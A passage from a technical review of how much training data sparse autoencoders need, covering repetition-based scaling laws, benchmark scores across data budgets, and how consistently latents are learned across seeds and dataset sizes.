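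Koriagin and colleagues don't state the units of D and N_eff. They must be thousands of latents and millions of activations, because only these units reproduce the published results. With a million unique activations and 128 million presentations, the law then gives 0.580, 0.587 and 0.585 for the three narrower dictionaries, compared with measured values of 0.580, 0.587 and 0.586. If latents and activations were counted individually, the law would give about 0.757 for a dictionary of 16,000 latents trained on hardly any data.

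Take a dictionary of 16,000 latents trained on 640 million presentations of 20 million unique activations:

1. The number of repeats is R = 640 / 20 − 1 = 31.
2. The repetition scale is R* = 103.3 × 16^(−0.526), or about 24.
3. The effective count is N_eff = 20 × [1 + 24 × (1 − e^(−31/24))], or about 368 million.
4. The explained variance is 0.760 − 0.328 × 16^(−0.486) − 0.440 × 368^(−0.477). This is 0.760 − 0.085 − 0.026, or about 0.65.

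The measured value lies between 0.647 and 0.652. The example also shows why there is a plateau. By the thirty-first repeat, an activation contributes only about 28% as much as a fresh one, and the 640 million presentations are equivalent to 368 million fresh activations. Using 640 million fresh activations instead would raise the predicted explained variance by only 0.006, because the data term is already small. The shortage of latents lowers this autoencoder's predicted explained variance about three times as much as the shortage of data does.

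The law's typical error over the 96 runs is 0.0048. That is small on the scale of explained variance but about as large as the tolerance that defines a sufficient buffer. In several parts of the grid the error exceeds the tolerance, with 0.0081 for the widest dictionary at the shortest training length and 0.0059 for the narrowest at the longest. When Koriagin and colleagues read the sufficient buffers off the fitted curves, they got the measured answer in six of the twelve combinations and one step too much in the other six. (The inferred units give the same six matches.)

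For this reason the law is a poor guide to how the buffer should grow with width. At 1.28 billion presentations, it gives a smallest sufficient buffer of about 35, 49, 68 and 93 million unique activations for the four widths, which is close to growth with the square root of the dictionary size rather than proportional growth. The discrepancy comes mostly from the narrow dictionaries. The law predicts that doubling the presentations from 640 million to 1.28 billion should raise the explained variance of the narrowest one by about 0.006, but it rose by 0.0008. Because the law predicts gains from fresh data that no longer helps, it overestimates the buffer that narrow dictionaries need.

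Koriagin and colleagues also tested predictions for runs left out of the fit. A fit to only the shortest and longest training lengths predicted the middle one with a typical error of 0.0031. A fit to the three narrower dictionaries predicted the widest one well at 1.28 billion presentations, but less accurately with shorter training, when that dictionary was far from its plateau. For the other layers and models, they kept the shape of the curve and refitted its level, which brought the error below 0.001. That is a fairly easy test, because the curve at one width just rises and flattens, so there is little room for error in its shape.

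### Choosing a buffer in practice

Based on these results, Koriagin and colleagues recommend storing the smallest buffer on the plateau and replaying it for the rest of training. With 1.28 billion presentations, this cuts storage 64-fold for a dictionary of 16,000 latents but only 8-fold for one of 128,000, which still needs 1.19 TiB for one layer. A team that shares one buffer between several dictionaries has to size it for the widest, so it can't count on the 64-fold saving.

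Koriagin and colleagues suggest finding the plateau with either the fitted law or a pilot sweep, but a short pilot would mislead anyone training a wide dictionary. With 128 million presentations, 16 million unique activations looked sufficient for 128,000 latents. Training ten times as long required ten times as many unique activations. A full-length pilot avoids this problem, but it includes the run with all fresh activations that the buffer was supposed to make unnecessary, so it is worthwhile only if many later autoencoders use the same layer.

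A rule of thumb of 1,200 unique activations per latent is easier to apply. By this rule, the smallest runs of Ghosh and colleagues, with 5 million activations for 16,384 latents, would have had about a quarter of the activations they needed for reconstruction, although their model and sparsity differ. A million latents would need about 1.28 billion unique activations, as many as the longest runs in the grid used without repeats. But this estimate extrapolates from dictionaries an eighth as wide. The main grid also used only k = 32, and nobody has repeated it at another sparsity.

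Another way to save storage is to compress each activation instead of keeping fewer of them. Yeung (2026) tried this on GPT-2 in *How Small Can We Go?*. Retraining on activations rounded from 32-bit to 16-bit kept 60.6% of the original features. Most of the loss had little to do with the rounding, because retraining after changing one value in a million by the smallest possible amount kept only 70.5%. Koriagin and colleagues already assume 16-bit storage, and they didn't check whether replay changes which features an autoencoder learns.

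### Why the two growth rates differ

Gao and colleagues' n^0.65 describes how much training an autoencoder needs before its error settles. Koriagin and colleagues held the amount of training fixed and found that the variety of data needed to come within 0.005 of the best result grows roughly in proportion to dictionary size. More training can't teach an autoencoder a feature that its buffer lacks, so the two quantities need not grow at the same rate.

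The grid is consistent with both. If 640 million presentations are about enough for 16,000 latents, where doubling them gained almost nothing, then with an exponent of 0.65, 32,000 latents would need about 1 billion, 64,000 about 1.6 billion and 128,000 about 2.5 billion. By that estimate, the two widest dictionaries had not yet converged at 1.28 billion, and only those two gained noticeably from the last doubling. From the same starting point, the million-latent dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* would need about 10 billion presentations. They got 16 billion, which would be enough, whereas Zaher and colleagues estimated that they needed 60 billion. Llama and Gemma activations may not be equally hard to fit, so both estimates are uncertain, but the sixfold gap between them comes entirely from the choice of starting point.

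Theory also supports at least proportional growth in the number of different samples. The identifiability theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires at least as many data points as features, because fewer wouldn't contain enough information to determine the features. The 1,200 activations per latent in the grid are far above this minimum. *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (2014) gives a lower bound on the total squared error of any method that learns p directions from N independent samples. With a fixed number of active directions, this bound is proportional to p²/N. The bound on the average error per direction is then proportional to p/N, so keeping that average constant requires N to grow at least in proportion to p.

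Unique activations can't keep growing in proportion to the dictionary while presentations grow only as n^0.6 or n^0.65, because a run can't use more unique activations than it has presentations. From a starting point of 20 million unique activations and 640 million presentations at 16,000 latents, the two counts would become equal at about 330 million latents with n^0.65 and about 95 million with n^0.6. Beyond that point, every presentation would have to be a new activation, and the number of presentations would have to grow at least as fast as the dictionary. This is another reason the sublinear law of Gao and colleagues has to fail eventually. Anthropic's widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, was already within a factor of ten of that range.

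## What is lost when the data are cut a hundredfold?

An autoencoder trained on 5 million activations scores about as well on most benchmark measures as one trained on 500 million, but its reconstructions are worse. On Gemma-2-2B, they damage the model's predictions 1.4 to 2 times as much on average, depending on the type of autoencoder. These results come from the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, which varied the number of activations far more widely than it varied the text they came from.

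### The experiment

Ghosh and colleagues ran web text from FineWeb through three language models and took activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, but used only 65,536 for Qwen3-8B. They trained the ReLU autoencoders with six sparsity penalties and the other types with targets of 80 or 160 active latents, for a total of 60 combinations of model, type, width and sparsity.

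They trained every combination on 500 million activations and on random subsets of 5, 25 and 50 million, then scored the resulting 240 autoencoders with SAEBench. They also trained another 180 on subsets chosen for variety. They report one run for each combination and budget, so their results don't show how much a score would change with a different seed.

The smaller budgets save limited computation because the language model processed the full text at every budget. If producing an activation takes as much computation as training on it, the 5-million setting still uses 50.5% of the computation of the full one. If producing it takes ten times as much, the figure is 91%. Saving more would require processing less text, which the experiment doesn't test.

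### One autoencoder in detail

The table shows the scores of the BatchTopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents and k = 80 on Gemma-2-2B. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
| One minus absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
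| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Spurious correlation removal, n = 20 | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, n = 20 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

The autoencoder fails to recover 2.1% of the loss when trained on 5 million activations and 1.3% when trained on 500 million. Its reconstructions therefore raise the language model's loss about 1.6 times as much with the smaller dataset, although loss recovered differs by less than one percentage point. Three quarters of the improvement comes from increasing the data from 5 to 25 million activations.

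The last improvement, from 1.5% to 1.3%, is about the smallest these scores can show, because all the loss-recovered scores for Gemma-2-2B move in steps of about 0.0016. This is probably because the model ran in bf16, which rounds any loss between 2 and 4 to the nearest 1/64. The scores for Pythia-160M, which ran in 32-bit arithmetic, have no such steps.

The interpretability score seems to peak at 50 million activations, but the drop of 0.014 after that may be noise. Chanin estimates that two single evaluations have to differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. The sparse probing score rises by 0.055, falls by 0.058 and rises again by 0.036. These changes are slightly larger than the evaluation noise. Differences between training runs are a more plausible explanation than the amount of data, because there is no obvious reason for concepts to become harder to find at 50 million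 activations and easier again at 500 million.

### Separating trends from noise

Ghosh and colleagues describe most of these measures as non-monotonic, meaning the scores don't rise or fall steadily with more data. Four points, each from a single run, aren't enough to distinguish such a pattern from a steady trend with noise. Their paired tests for Gemma-2-2B are more informative. For each width and sparsity setting, they subtract the small run's score from the 500-million run's score, then test whether the average difference is zero. There are 12 pairs for ReLU and 4 for BatchTopK. The table gives the average differences, with p-values in brackets. A positive difference means the 500-million run scored higher.

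| Measure | ReLU, against 5 million | ReLU, against 50 million | BatchTopK, against 5 million | BatchTopK, against 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005 (<0.001) | +0.002 (0.014) | +0.007 (0.006) | +0.002 (0.092) |
| Automated interpretability | +0.020 (<0.001) | +0.006 (0.085) | +0.032 (0.039) | +0.003 (0.734) |
| One minus absorption | −0.098 (<0.001) | −0.030 (<0.001) | −0.032 (0.516) | −0.055 (0.135) |
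| Sparse probing | +0.018 (0.008) | +0.004 (0.363) | −0.022 (0.355) | −0.006 (0.769) |
| Spurious correlation removal | +0.007 (0.287) | +0.003 (0.454) | −0.055 (0.173) | −0.034 (0.133) |
| Targeted probe perturbation | +0.001 (0.016) | 0.000 (0.616) | −0.023 (0.080) | −0.018 (0.225) |
| RAVEL | +0.016 (0.123) | +0.005 (0.555) | +0.024 (0.006) | +0.009 (0.231) |
| Unlearning | +0.009 (0.602) | −0.008 (0.418) | +0.060 (0.076) | +0.047 (0.005) |

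Autoencoders of both types score reliably worse on loss recovered and interpretability when trained on 5 million activations than on 500 million. With 50 million, the gap in loss recovered is small and the gap in interpretability is no longer reliable. The BatchTopK autoencoder described above is atypical on interpretability, since it gained only 0.006 from 5 to 500 million activations, while the other three gained between 0.035 and 0.046.

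Including the comparisons with 25 million, there are 48 tests, so two or three p-values below 0.05 would be expected by chance, but there were 17. A strict correction for the number of tests lowers the threshold to about 0.001. Six results meet it, all for ReLU: loss recovered at 5 million, interpretability at 5 and 25 million, and absorption at all three budgets. BatchTopK had little chance of meeting this threshold with only four pairs.

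The tests also assume the pairs are independent, but they may not be. Ghosh and colleagues cite *dictionary_learning*, a training library by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller that can train a whole list of autoencoders from a single buffer of activations. If the 12 ReLU autoencoders were trained on the same batches, an unrepresentative sample would have affected all of them.

Differences in L0 also complicate the ReLU comparison for loss recovered. L0 can vary under a fixed sparsity penalty, and the wider ReLU autoencoders had 6% to 24% more active latents after training on 500 million activations than on 5 million. More active latents improve reconstruction by themselves. BatchTopK kept L0 within about 2% of its target on Gemma-2-2B, so its gap in loss recovered is better evidence of an effect of training on more activations.

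### More data can increase absorption

In Ghosh and colleagues' results for ReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, absorption systematically increased with more data. It averaged 17% with 5 million activations, 21% with 25 million, 24% with 50 million and 27% with 500 million, and was higher at 500 million than at 5 million in all 12 settings. They write only that more data does not systematically reduce absorption.

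The training loss explains this better than L0 does. Absorption lowers the loss, as described earlier, so an autoencoder that fits its objective more closely will have more of it. In these results, absorption is generally worse when fewer latents are active, but the wider ReLU autoencoders had more active latents at 500 million and still had more absorption.

The Matryoshka autoencoders support this explanation. Each of their smaller groups of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, so the loss increases if a general latent in the group doesn't fire because a specific latent outside the group covers the same case. On Gemma-2-2B, their average absorption fell from 5.4% with 5 million activations to 1.6% with 500 million, and it fell in all four settings. More training data thus seems to move each type of autoencoder closer to what its objective rewards, which for ReLU includes absorption.

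### The results differ between models

The next table compares 5 million with 500 million activations for the two models on which Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders of both widths. Each entry is the average of their published scores over all widths and sparsity settings.

| Model and type | Loss not recovered | Automated interpretability | One minus absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 1.9% → 1.3% | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.83 → 0.73 |
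| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 1.7% → 1.0% | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | 2.0% → 1.0% | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 1.9% → 1.2% | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.95 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 4.9% → 5.0% | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.78 → 0.61 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 5.2% → 3.5% | 0.71 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.87 |
| Pythia-160M, JumpReLU | 4.7% → 3.8% | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.84 → 0.87 |
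| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 5.6% → 4.0% | 0.72 → 0.78 | 0.83 → 0.93 |

The amount of data affected interpretability much more clearly in Pythia-160M than in Gemma-2-2B. In all 24 Pythia settings, the interpretability score was higher with 500 million activations than with 5 million. For BatchTopK, every increase in data raised the score in every setting. The average rose from 0.71 to 0.74, 0.76 and then 0.79, and had not levelled off at 50 million activations.

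Part of the gain may come from a drop in L0, the number of active latents, because BatchTopK did not keep L0 at its target on Pythia-160M. The wider autoencoder with a target of 80 had an L0 of 352 after 5 million activations and 268 after 500 million, and latents are usually easier to describe when fewer are active. But L0 is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because in the narrower autoencoder with k = 160 it fell only from 217 to 205, and the score still rose from 0.732 to 0.807.

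Extra data brought no such gain on Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three models. The interpretability score, averaged over the six BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, was 0.85 with 5 million activations and 0.84 with 500 million. Perhaps the scores were already so high with 5 million that there was little room for improvement, but three models are too few to establish how the amount of data needed varies with model size.

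In one group, the ReLU autoencoders on Pythia-160M, reconstruction improved and then worsened as the data increased. The unrecovered share of the loss was 4.9% with 5 million activations, 4.4% with 25 million and with 50 million, and 5.0% with 500 million. These autoencoders had 1% to 6% fewer active latents at 500 million than at 50 million, which may account for part of the decline.

Some scores fell sharply as the data increased. Between 5 and 500 million activations, the average score of the JumpReLU autoencoders on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.32 to 0.18 on spurious correlation removal and from 0.26 to 0.12 on targeted probe perturbation. Ghosh and colleagues call targeted probe perturbation remarkably insensitive to the amount of data, which is true of the two Gemma-2-2B autoencoders they discuss in detail but not of the Qwen3-8B ones. Given Chanin's doubts about both scores, the drops are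 weak evidence that more data makes autoencoders worse.

None of the eight measures tests rare features much, so the good scores at 5 million activations are mainly evidence about common ones. The differences between the budgets were much larger when the same study compared individual latents.

### Did the smaller runs also take fewer steps?

As noted earlier, a fixed number of steps, single use of each activation and a constant batch size of 2,048 can't all hold in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. Whether the small runs had only less data or also less training depends on which of the three gives way:

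- If the number of steps varied, the 5-million run took only about 2,440 and had a hundredth of the training as well as a hundredth of the data.
- If the batch size varied, each step of the 5-million run used only about 20 activations. The gradient at each step would be much noisier, and BatchTopK would choose its active latents across 20 activations instead of 2,048.
- If the trainer reused activations, it presented each one about 100 times in the 5-million run. Only the variety of the data would then differ between budgets, as in the experiment by Koriagin and colleagues.

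A run of 2,440 steps would also conflict with the stated sparsity warm-up of 5,000 steps. In the library of Marks and colleagues, such a warm-up raises the sparsity penalty linearly from the start of training, so the run would end with the penalty at 49% of its intended strength.

The L0 of the ReLU autoencoders suggests that the penalty didn't stop halfway through its warm-up in the 5-million-activation runs. At the strongest penalty, 0.060, the Gemma-2-2B autoencoder with 16,384 latents had 83.4 active latents after 5 million activations and 84.0 after 500 million. At half that penalty, 0.030, it had 271 after 500 million, so a 5-million run whose penalty stopped halfway should have ended with far more than 83. In the wider dictionaries, the 5-million runs had fewer active latents than the 500-million runs, whereas an unfinished warm-up would have caused more. So either the short runs used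 a shorter warm-up than the paper lists, or they took more than 5,000 steps.

The size of the gap in reconstruction suggests that the 5 million activations were used once rather than repeated. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted predicts that 5 million activations used once leave about 1.5 times as much variance unexplained as 500 million used once. If the 5 million are repeated to give 500 million presentations, the law predicts only 1.06 times as much. The two BatchTopK autoencoders of that width on Gemma-2-2B did 1.6 and 1.9 times as much damage to the model's predictions when trained on 5 million activations as when trained on 500 million. The comparison is rough because the law describes explained variance on Llama-3.1 8B with k = 32, damage to predictions need not grow in proportion to unexplained variance, and none of the runs behind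 the law had fewer than 128 million presentations.

The number of steps in the training code or logs would settle the question, and the answer affects what a researcher with only 5 million activations should do. If the small runs were short, too little training explains some of the lost quality, and more passes over the same activations might restore it without requiring more storage. If the small runs already made 100 passes over their activations, more passes would achieve little, and only new activations would help. If the batches were tiny, part of the gap may come from a learning rate chosen for batches of 2,048.

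The case for small datasets also depends on whether training was cut a hundredfold along with the data. If it was, scores close to the reference would be more impressive than the same scores after a full-length run. But the experiment would then not isolate the effect of data, which was the stated reason for fixing the number of steps.

### Scores tracked during a single run

One can study the same question with less compute by saving an autoencoder at several points during one long run and scoring each copy. But more data again means more steps, and a copy saved partway through differs from a finished short run. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, start lowering the learning rate after 80% of the training, which usually reduces the loss further. A copy saved at 50 million activations hasn't had that final phase and will tend to look worse than a run planned to end there.

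Even so, the reconstruction results are similar. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an older post on the LessWrong forum, describes autoencoders for a one-layer model, most of them trained on 245 million tokens, or about 60,000 steps of 4,096 activations. Loss recovered and L0 had generally levelled off by then, although loss recovered sometimes improved slightly with longer training. The post cites this as a reason to think longer runs would not change its conclusions much. It doesn't address whether the features would have kept changing.

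Karvonen and colleagues saw early gains in SAEBench, mostly within the first tenth of training, which also fits the paired tests. A tenth of 500 million activations is 50 million, and at that budget the tests on Gemma-2-2B show few reliable differences apart from absorption.

Gao and colleagues found that the probe loss of several GPT-4 autoencoders fell throughout training, even though the training used no labels for the concepts tested. Sparse probing accuracy in SAEBench, by contrast, changed little with the amount of data. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because probe loss depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy. For example, a latent that separates French from other languages more cleanly can keep lowering the probe loss after accuracy has stopped rising. The GPT-4 autoencoders were also trained on a far more capable model, so they may have needed longer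 to learn the same concepts.

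## Does more data lead to the same features each time?

More data makes the latents of two autoencoders more alike, but differences remain even after billions of activations. When Ghosh and colleagues cut the training data for a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B from 500 million activations to 50 million, most benchmark scores hardly changed, but only 29% of its latents closely matched latents from the full run. It is hard to say how much of this mismatch comes from the missing data, because two autoencoders trained on the same activations also learn different latents if they start from different random weights.

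### Matching the latents of two autoencoders

Latents have no natural order. Shuffling the rows of an autoencoder's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way leaves its output unchanged, but latent 17 may now be latent 9,402. A comparison of two autoencoders therefore has to begin by finding each latent's counterpart. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, do this in four steps:

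1. They compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction of one autoencoder and every decoder direction of the other.
2. They use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to give each latent a different partner so that the sum of the similarities is as large as possible.
3. They repeat both steps with the encoder directions.
4. They count a latent as shared if both assignments give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

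In this invented example, autoencoders A and B have three latents each. Every cell gives the decoder similarity and then the encoder similarity.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| A2 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.12 / 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.38 / 0.35 |

Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives the highest total decoder similarity, 1.75, compared with 1.44 for the next best pairing. The same pairing is best for the encoders, so the two assignments agree on all three latents. However, only A1 counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7. A2 and A3 have these partners mainly because every latent must have one. A3's decoder is slightly closer to B2's than to B3's, but B2 is paired with A2. At a threshold of 0.3, all three latents would count as shared.

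A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so even two shared latents can differ noticeably. But 0.7 is still far above chance. The best match between one random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space and 16,384 others typically has a similarity of only about 0.08.

A simpler method than one-to-one matching pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other autoencoder, even if several latents share that neighbour. Paulo and Belrose found that the choice of method makes little difference. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use the simpler method with decoder directions only, and they got almost the same set of matched latents with one-to-one matching. How a study treats dead latents can matter more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive only if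 its own encoder and decoder directions have a similarity above 0.1, which filters out collapsed latents.

### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Each Pythia run had about 244,000 training tokens per latent, as many as the narrowest *Gemma Scope* autoencoders, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation for the differences between those runs.

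The similarities in the Pythia experiment formed two groups, one high and one low. Paulo and Belrose call the latents in the low group orphans. Many orphans were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to something else. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average run appeared in none of the other eight.

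In these experiments, longer training increased the overlap in learned features, while more latents or a larger k reduced it. On GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders had more overlap than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the same difference with more runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a billion activations, and estimated how often each latent reappears in another run. They call a latent stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it does so at most 5% of the time. They then compared several types of autoencoder:

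| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |

At a similar L0, the ReLU autoencoder is much more stable but reconstructs worse. ReLU is still more stable when explained variance is almost equal, as in the second and third rows.

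However, it isn't settled whether standard or TopK autoencoders learn more consistent features. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent. Paulo and Belrose suggested that different rates of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

### Overlap with the full-data run

Ghosh and colleagues used this matching procedure to compare each autoencoder trained on less data with the autoencoder of the same type trained on 500 million activations from the same model. The table gives the results for 5, 25 and 50 million activations, in that order.

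| Model and type | Encoder and decoder assignments agree | Shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 76% → 83% → 85% | 28.4% → 41.1% → 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 67% → 80% → 83% | 2.2% → 16.9% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 70% → 79% → 82% | 18.6% → 25.2% → 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66% → 81% → 85% | 1.1% → 8.8% → 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 74% → 78% → 80% | 23.5% → 29.1% → 32.2% |
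| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47% → 65% → 69% | 1.7% → 8.4% → 14.9% |

In every row, the shared fraction rises with each increase in data. For BatchTopK, it grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 between 25 and 50 million activations, while loss recovered barely changes. So reconstruction is a poor indicator of whether individual latents have stabilized.

Agreement between the assignments is much easier to reach. With 5 million activations, two thirds of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma-2-2B had the same partner in both assignments, although the average decoder similarity of matched pairs was only 0.454. As in the three-latent example, agreement shows that a latent has a recognisable best partner, but the two may still represent different features.

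The shared fraction also depends on the threshold, and the effect differs between ReLU and BatchTopK. On Qwen3-8B with 50 million activations, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 and then 0.3 raises the shared fraction from 30% to 41% and 62% for ReLU, and from 18% to 49% and 73% for BatchTopK, which overtakes ReLU at the lower thresholds. Many BatchTopK latents seem to have moved part of the way towards their partners, so the figures at 0.7 overstate how much the small runs differ from the full run. On Pythia-160M, however, ReLU has the higher shared fraction at all three thresholds.

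### Signs of a shared starting point

Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents from the 5-million and 500-million ReLU runs on Gemma-2-2B. Two of the pairs have identical index numbers, 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other, while the third pair is 411 and 2629. If the runs had started from independent random weights, the index number of a latent's partner would be arbitrary. The chance of identical numbers in two of three pairs would be about one in 90 million for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and smaller for a wider one.

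These two runs therefore almost certainly began with the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues kept the training configuration fixed across budgets, which would have this effect if it included a fixed seed. In that case, their other runs probably shared starting weights too, but three pairs from one model can't confirm that. Anyone with the trained autoencoders could check by counting how many matched features have the same index number in both runs, since independent runs would have almost none.

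Shared starting weights can raise the overlap even when the two runs haven't learned the same features. A latent that moves only a little from its starting direction still resembles its counterpart in the other run. A latent that dies early in both runs hardly moves, and could count as a perfect match. The first of the three pairs may be a mild case of this. Its average similarity is below 0.2, and one latent is described as being about the word "average" and surrounding mathematical expressions, while the other is described as being about LaTeX code and mathematical formatting. If both latents kept some of their shared starting direction, that would explain why the algorithm still paired them.

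Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in *Gemma Scope* also started from the same seed, and they suspect that this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, overlapping data may have further increased the match between runs. If the runs used the same text, the activations in a small run are a random subset of those in the full run. Two small runs with independent initial weights and different text would probably share fewer features with the reference than the table suggests.

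### The ceiling for the overlap

To interpret an overlap of 29%, we need to know how much two 500-million runs with different seeds would share. If they shared 40%, the 50-million run would have reached almost three quarters of the possible overlap, and most of its shortfall from 100% would have nothing to do with the amount of data. If they shared 90%, the lack of data would be the main cause of the shortfall. Ghosh and colleagues compare the small runs only with the reference, so their results don't distinguish these cases.

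Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) provide the closest substitute in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK autoencoders with three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. With k = 64 and 500 million tokens, 56% of latents were stable on Pythia-410M (16,384 latents) and 57% on GPT-2 small (12,288 latents). If Gemma-2-2B behaved similarly, 29% would be about half the maximum we could expect.

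This comparison is rough. Lim and colleagues don't check the encoder, which makes a match easier, but they require a feature to match in two other runs, which makes it harder. All their runs also used the data in the same order. They warn that this makes features easier to match across seeds, so runs with reshuffled data might agree less.

Lim and colleagues also found that the ceiling rises with data. On Pythia-70M with k = 64, separate runs learned more of the same features when trained on more data. Excluding latents that matched in only one of the other two runs, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Two runs of 50 million tokens therefore disagree with each other as well as with a longer run.

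That holds only if the autoencoder is sparse enough. After a billion tokens, 64% of all latents were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and 3.4% with k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 autoencoder were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. This may help explain the low BatchTopK overlap on Pythia-160M in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, where L0 was between about 200 and 350. At that L0, even two full runs might share few latents.

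Gerasimov and colleagues measured feature stability over the widest range of data, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens on GPT-2, and trained separate autoencoders with several seeds for each amount. The unstable fraction fell early and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable fraction was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but increasingly slowly. In their main experiment, which used a billion tokens, two runs shared about 75% of their latents on average by the decoder-only test. This is close to the 70.5% in Yeung's retraining experiment on GPT-2.

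Estimates of the ceiling range from 30% for a wide dictionary on Llama 3 8B to about 75% for a narrow one on GPT-2, so a figure from one experiment can't be relied on for another.

### When theory predicts the same features

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when an autoencoder trained on a random fraction q of the data should learn the same directions as one trained on all of it. They measure the distance between two autoencoders with parameters θ and θ′ as

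d(θ, θ′) = min over P of ‖D(θ) − D(θ′)P‖

Here D(θ) contains the decoder directions, scaled to length one, and P reorders the latents. The distance is zero if the two sets of directions are identical apart from their order. They define the encoder distance in the same way. The theorem states that for any fixed q above zero, both distances go to zero, in probability, as the full sample grows without limit. It has four assumptions:

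- Both runs minimise the same expected loss, with the same architecture, preprocessing and weighting of the data.
- On each sample, the average loss converges to the expected loss for all possible autoencoders at once.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
- All autoencoders with the lowest expected loss have the same encoder and decoder directions apart from one common reordering, and any autoencoder with clearly different directions has a clearly higher loss.

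Suppose the average loss on a sample is always within *a* of the expected loss, and training ends within *η* of the best loss on the sample. The trained autoencoder's expected loss is then at most 2*a* + *η* above the lowest possible. By the last assumption, its directions approach the best ones as *a* and *η* shrink. This is true of both runs, so their directions also approach each other.

The assumption of a common loss is reasonable with random sampling. BatchTopK could be an exception if the small runs used smaller batches, because it selects active latents across a whole batch. The average loss also plausibly converges if the sample grows by adding new texts.

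The assumption about training is doubtful because the loss has many local optima. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to these optima. The assumption that the best dictionary is unique is also doubtful. It fails if the best dictionary has even one dead latent, since the direction of a latent that never fires doesn't affect the reconstruction. It can also fail when features form a hierarchy, such as "dog" and "poodle", because the data may not determine the poodle direction, as shown earlier.

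Experiments with different seeds are also evidence against these two assumptions. The proof also applies to two runs on the full data, so it implies that their differences vanish as the data grows. But in the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable fraction levelled off well above zero. Results at 10 billion tokens can't refute a theorem about the limit, but the plateau suggests that at least one assumption fails in practice.

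Even if all four assumptions held, the theorem would not determine how much data to use. With q fixed at 1%, the small sample also grows without limit, so the theorem implies nothing about how 5 million activations compare with 500 million.

### Missed features or interchangeable ones?

If the assumption about training fails, there may be one correct set of features, and each run finds only some of them. More data, longer training or combining several runs could then help. If the assumption of a unique best dictionary fails, several sets of latents describe the same activations equally well, so no amount of data would single out one set as correct. An unstable latent is then one of many possible ways to divide up a region of activation space.

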